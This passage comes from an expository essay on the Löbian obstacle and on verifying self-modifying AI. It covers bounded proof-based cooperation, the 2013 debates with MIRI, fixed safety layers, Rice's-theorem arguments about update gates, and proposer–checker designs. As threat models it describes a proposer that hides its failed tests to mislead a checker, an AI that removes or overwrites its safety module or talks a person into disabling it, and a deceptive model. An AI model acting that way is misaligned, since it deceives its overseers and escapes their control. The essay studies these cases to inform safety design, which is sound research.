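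Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

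The formalization decides 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit, that another program's search fails. In one of them, DUPOC plays a program that defects only if it proves that its opponent is CUPOD. That search fails, so the program cooperates. DUPOC would cooperate too if it could prove that the program cooperates, but it would need a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of k symbols fails.

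If DUPOC could find such a proof, the system could prove in about k symbols that it has no contradiction of about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether it can. A parent with a limit of k symbols would need to prove at least this much to guarantee the proofs of a successor with the same axioms and limit, so it is also unknown whether a bounded agent can trust an equal in this way.

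## Whether the problem matters for AI as it is built

The agents described so far approve a successor only after proving something about it or reasoning with idealised probabilities. AI systems in practical use do neither. Critics pointed this out as soon as MIRI published its work in 2013, and argued that the Löbian obstacle had little to do with real AI. By contrast, other writers have more recently claimed that theorems of this kind make it impossible to verify any general AI that changes itself.

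### People manage without proofs

The dispute started in the comments on a 2013 blog post, *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Its author, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, asked why nobody had found Christiano's self-describing probabilities decades earlier, since the ideas behind them went back to the 1940s. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who worked on AI and software verification, replied that MIRI had oversold the result. He said that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without overcoming Löb's theorem, and that he had seen no argument that AI would be different.

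Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the work, but thought Steinhardt had missed the point, which was that nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason this way successfully, such a framework may well exist, but nobody can tell what it is just from their success. Christiano was happy with any method that led to justified beliefs, whether or not it used proof.

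Benja Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment in which a computer runs an exact copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The copy might rely on careful human judgement and either end up with different values or stop working. Or it might realise that human judgement could not provide the confidence each change required, and give up long before the billionth change. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence except formal proof.

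This repeats the argument from accumulated error and has the same weak points. Another commenter expected mistakes in self-modification to be unusually harmful, because a program that misjudges a change to its own decision-making may get every later decision wrong, while someone who misjudges a situation makes only one bad decision.

Steinhardt confirmed that he and Fallenstein mainly disagreed about whether some kind of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic could be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it. The human example doesn't settle the question, because people change very little about how their brains work. At an October 2013 meeting recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky put humans at about 2 on a scale of self-modification from 0 for a bacterium to 10 for a superintelligent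 machine. Steinhardt, who was also there, accepted that figure.

### Successors that are easy to check

Steinhardt also pointed out that programmers prove facts about programs all the time. An analysis tool takes a program and a requirement, such as never using memory before reserving it, and reports that the program meets the requirement, that it doesn't, or that the result is inconclusive. Every such tool will be inconclusive for some programs, but an AI that gets this result for a change to its own code can try a different change.

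Steinhardt sketched how this might work for an AI that wants to replace the routine that chooses its actions. The AI sorts the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. For each group, it lists all the groups the new routine could lead to, adding extra ones where it isn't sure. If the requirement holds along every path through the list, it holds for the new routine. A computer can always complete this check, because the list is finite. The AI will reject some good routines, but it can choose routines that are easy to check. He also suggested the more general rule of accepting any change that came with a proof of its safety.

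Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started from that same rule. Steinhardt trusted an AI that followed it because he assumed that a change with a proof of safety is safe. Löb's theorem prevents the AI from proving this about its own proof system.

The finite check avoids the difficulty only because the AI analyses what its successor will do. Suppose AI 1 builds AI 2, and so on up to AI 1,000,000, whose design AI 1 could not understand. Because AI 1 can't analyse that design in advance, it has to rely on the reasoning of every AI in the line. It must argue that AI 999,999 will build only safe successors because AI 999,998 built only safe ones, and so on back to itself.

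Another commenter had written a checker for programs in .NET, Microsoft's software platform. It tracks the type of data each instruction leaves for the next. Its programmer had invented this strategy, and the checker only filled in the details for each program. A general AI would have to invent its own strategies, and its parent could not list them all beforehand.

How much the obstacle matters therefore depends on how much a parent leaves to its successor. If each rewrite changes a piece of code the parent can analyse, existing methods may be enough. The obstacle appears when the successor will approve further rewrites using reasoning the parent can't anticipate. Steinhardt mainly objected that MIRI had given no concrete example of a realistic system in this position. Fallenstein answered that nobody could describe a real self-rewriting general AI, because nobody could yet describe any general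 AI. Since then, systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have rewritten much of their own code, but they accept changes based on tests, so they aren't the example Steinhardt asked for.

### Keeping an outer layer fixed

A commenter in the thread raised a further objection with a story. An AI bakes cakes using a robot arm in a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI's designers then let it rewrite its own code, provided the module approves. The commenter asked whether the module would really have to refuse if the AI proposed replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

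An AI's plan-checking module could approve a new sorting routine by proving that it puts every list in the same order as the old one, without relying on anyone's future proofs. Wei Dai made a similar suggestion in 2004. The AI could also improve its planner freely, because the module would still check every plan. Changing the module itself is harder. A better module might detect dangers that the old one misses, but to approve it, the old module would have to rely on judgements it could not make itself.

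The designers could forbid changes to the module, which would make it part of an inviolate level. In a 2024 online exchange with Abram Demski, a reader proposed something similar for learned systems: assume that the learning algorithm stays fixed while the AI it trains becomes very capable. Deep learning already works this way, since the training procedure stays the same while the network changes. The reader thought it might be easier to show that such an AI would turn out well than to solve full self-modification.

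Demski doubted this. When nobody knows what algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that the network contains an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement. Theorems about where training would eventually lead don't help much, because an interesting system would take far too long to reach that point. The reader replied that a good enough guarantee about the whole system would also cover any agent inside it, but did not expect that people could produce such a guarantee within two decades.

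A fixed layer avoids Löb's theorem only if the rest of the system can't change or bypass it. Demski has argued that designers should care about this even if they never intend an AI to modify itself. If an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect working against it and must make sure it never gets that chance. This seems a stronger reason to study tiling than the prospect of a million rewrites, because it applies even to an AI that has never rewritten itself.

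It is a reason to study what agents would want to change, though, and Löb's theorem is only one part of that. Demski said in the same exchange that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. Results about probabilities seemed strong enough to him, and he thought it better to prove that a system as a whole has certain properties than to prove each of its actions safe. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

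### Learned systems

At the October 2013 meeting, Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, asked about systems that learn from data. He imagined that Google had built a visual system good enough to guide a plane or a robot, using a neural network that nobody fully understood. He did not see why an AI containing this network would have to be dangerous, since the AI could learn the network's limitations.

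Yudkowsky was happy to include such a network, as long as a well-understood algorithm had trained it and it only described the world. He worried much more about learned components that chose actions, and most of all about ones that chose changes to the AI, where a single error could permanently distort its purpose. He wanted to begin with a design that allowed learning only where mistakes were tolerable. He thought it far less promising to add such a design to a finished system that had learned everything.

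AI has mostly developed in the way he hoped to avoid. In a typical coding agent, a single language model reads the code, decides what is wrong with it and writes the change. The same learned parameters describe the world and choose the actions, so designers can't apply strict standards to one job and looser ones to the other. Progress on the Löbian obstacle would not by itself fix this, because the obstacle concerns agents whose reasons for acting are already explicit enough to check.

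Steinhardt asked whether statistical guarantees could replace proof. Yudkowsky trusted them when their assumptions hold. If 1,000 random draws from a barrel produce no failures, the chance of a failure on the next draw from the same barrel is below one in a thousand. But an AI that has become superintelligent will face situations unlike those in its tests, so the test results don't give the same guarantee about its later actions.

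Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a probe to Mars, for which engineers prove some properties, test others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought Mars was too easy a case, because little in space interferes with a probe and its designers can assume that disturbances stay within certain limits. Such limits are harder to assume for an AI. This is a problem for proofs as well as tests, because a proof that an AI will behave well in the world also needs assumptions about how the world will affect it.

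### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers think self-modifying AI faces a more basic barrier than Löb's theorem. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, a paper from October 2026, makes a closely related argument about gates, which are programs that must accept or reject each proposed update to an AI, for example by running tests. The paper uses a simple score: a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and so scores 0. A perfect gate would then accept every update that scores 1 and reject all others. For any gate, we can construct an update Q that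 it judges wrongly.

1. Q contains the gate's code and, by the same method as a quine, can obtain its own code.
2. Given the input 0, Q runs the gate on the proposal to replace the current program with Q. The gate always reaches a decision, so this step comes to an end.
3. If the gate accepts Q, Q outputs 0. Q is then no improvement, and the gate should have rejected it.
4. If the gate rejects Q, Q outputs 1. Q is then an improvement, and the gate should have accepted it.

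This limit also applies to a gate that flips coins, even if it only has to be right two times in three. A second program could work through every possible sequence of flips and give the more common verdict, which would make it a perfect gate with no randomness, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an attacker from writing Q, but Q still exists. The task remains impossible if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains at least one.

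Anyone with the gate's code can still verify Q by running the gate on it, seeing the verdict and working out what Q will output. A second gate could do this too, although it would fail on some other program. The argument rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. A gate can also avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything it can't verify. It would then miss some improvements, but missing an oddity like Q would matter very little.

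A given formal system can't verify certain programs. For example, if PA is consistent, it can't prove that a search for a contradiction in PA will never end. The Löbian obstacle is a limit of this kind, since it comes from the axioms that a parent shares with one particular successor. Fallenstein told Steinhardt in 2013 that MIRI's work on the obstacle had nothing to do with getting around undecidability.

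A gate can also run each candidate for at most T steps and score only what happens in that time. It can then judge every candidate on a finite list correctly by that score. Q no longer causes trouble, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

However, the limited score can rise while the AI gets worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a series of updates that each have this effect. Suppose an AI can solve ten tasks but takes too long on all of them, so it scores 0 on a timed test. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, it scores 5 on the test but can solve only five of the ten tasks, even though no part of the system was trying to fool the gate. Systems that improve themselves by testing are much more likely to suffer from this than from a program like Q. The paper suggests occasionally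 repeating the test with a longer time limit.

### Claims that safe self-modification is impossible

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its next version and treats programs alike if they compute the same thing. Then whether a program's safety status stays the same after the next change also depends only on what the program computes. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and doesn't turn a program that never answers into a safe one, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next change.

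That theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that lasting safety can be certified only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and so never for a general AI. For example, call a program safe if it answers every input with an even number. Let the rule add 2 to each of the program's answers, except that it turns 0 into 1. A program that always answers 0 is safe, but its next version is not. A program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, and so on. The rule meets all the theorem's conditions, yet this second program never stops changing, and a short proof by induction shows that all its versions are safe.

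Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question. Given the example above, proof may sometimes answer that question too.

The dispute about fixed programs is similar. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is contained, meaning that it won't harm people. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, and containment may depend on more than those. For example, two programs could give the same innocent answer, but one of them could first write a secret into its memory and erase it. Only that program leaks information, because someone watching its memory could learn the secret.

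Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle such cases, but a slightly different argument often does. Suppose a program carries out a long calculation without writing anything secret, and reveals the secret if the calculation ends. The program is contained only if the calculation runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every calculation whether it will. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because an AI might talk someone into releasing it.

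In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no test works for every AI. They argue that designers should therefore start from parts they have proved to have the right properties, and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of building an arbitrary AI and then trying to verify it. An unlimited number of AI systems can be built this way.

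Their simplest design adds a judge to a trained model. The judge is a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the model always stops, every output of the combined system satisfies the judge, whatever the model has learned. An agent that runs the model in a loop might never stop, so they add a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

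Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. It would have to recognise harmful outputs, including ones that are harmful only in combination. The judge is also a fixed outer layer, so the guarantee ends if the model rewrites it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines, even if each one always stops. But designers who choose the parts themselves need to certify it only for the machines those parts can form.

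### Untrusted proposers and trusted checkers

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another does not solve the problem. A supervisor that could fully verify a general AI would have to be equally general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end.

Even a neural network that nobody understands could be part of a system that acts only on proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) consider a design in which an untrusted proposer searches for an action and a proof that the action is good, and a small, trusted checker goes through the proof line by line. The proposer can be far more capable than the checker. At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he would not care what had produced a proof, provided it wasn't a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement.

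The design works because a valid proof stays valid whatever new information the checker receives. New evidence, however, can overturn a conclusion that earlier evidence supported. Suppose a rewrite fails one time in ten, and its proposer runs 1,000 tests, of which about 900 succeed. To get the rewrite accepted, the proposer shows the checker 100 of the successes and doesn't mention the other tests. The checker can confirm that all 100 results are genuine, but if it treats them as a random sample, it will conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

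Here the checker could guard against being misled by choosing the tests at random. Random tests don't help with arguments about situations nobody can test, such as how a successor will behave once it is much more capable. To judge such an argument, the checker has to consider what the proposer left out, which may take as much skill as producing the argument. In that case the checker can no longer be small and simple, and the worry about endless supervisors is partly justified after all.

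### Proofs written by machines

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also noted that people had to guide the search for proofs about large systems. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken about 20 person-years. People have to do much less of this work now. AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' machine-checked theory of programs that use proofs to cooperate, while the researchers chose the definitions and the statements to prove.

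If an AI writes proofs and a trusted program checks them, people can rely on the proofs without understanding how the AI found them or trusting its motives. They still have to make sure that the theorem means what they intend.

A proof covers only what its theorem states, which may be fairly narrow. Suppose a theorem states that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, as long as it runs only one task at a time. The program might still crash on a longer input or when it runs several tasks at once.

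Proofs of this kind also don't show what an AI is trying to do. Suppose an AI proved that the software that runs a language model never makes a memory error. The proof would hold whether the model was harmless or deceptive. A model's aims, so far as it has any, depend on billions of learned parameters, and nobody has a precise statement about those parameters that means "this model has good aims". If Yudkowsky was right that most of the difficulty lies in finding the right theorem to prove, making proofs easier to produce would leave most of the difficulty in place.

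Proofs may do more to keep an outer layer fixed. An AI could escape its safety module by using a memory error in the surrounding software to overwrite the module. A proof that the software contains no such errors would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent other methods, such as persuading a person to switch the module off.
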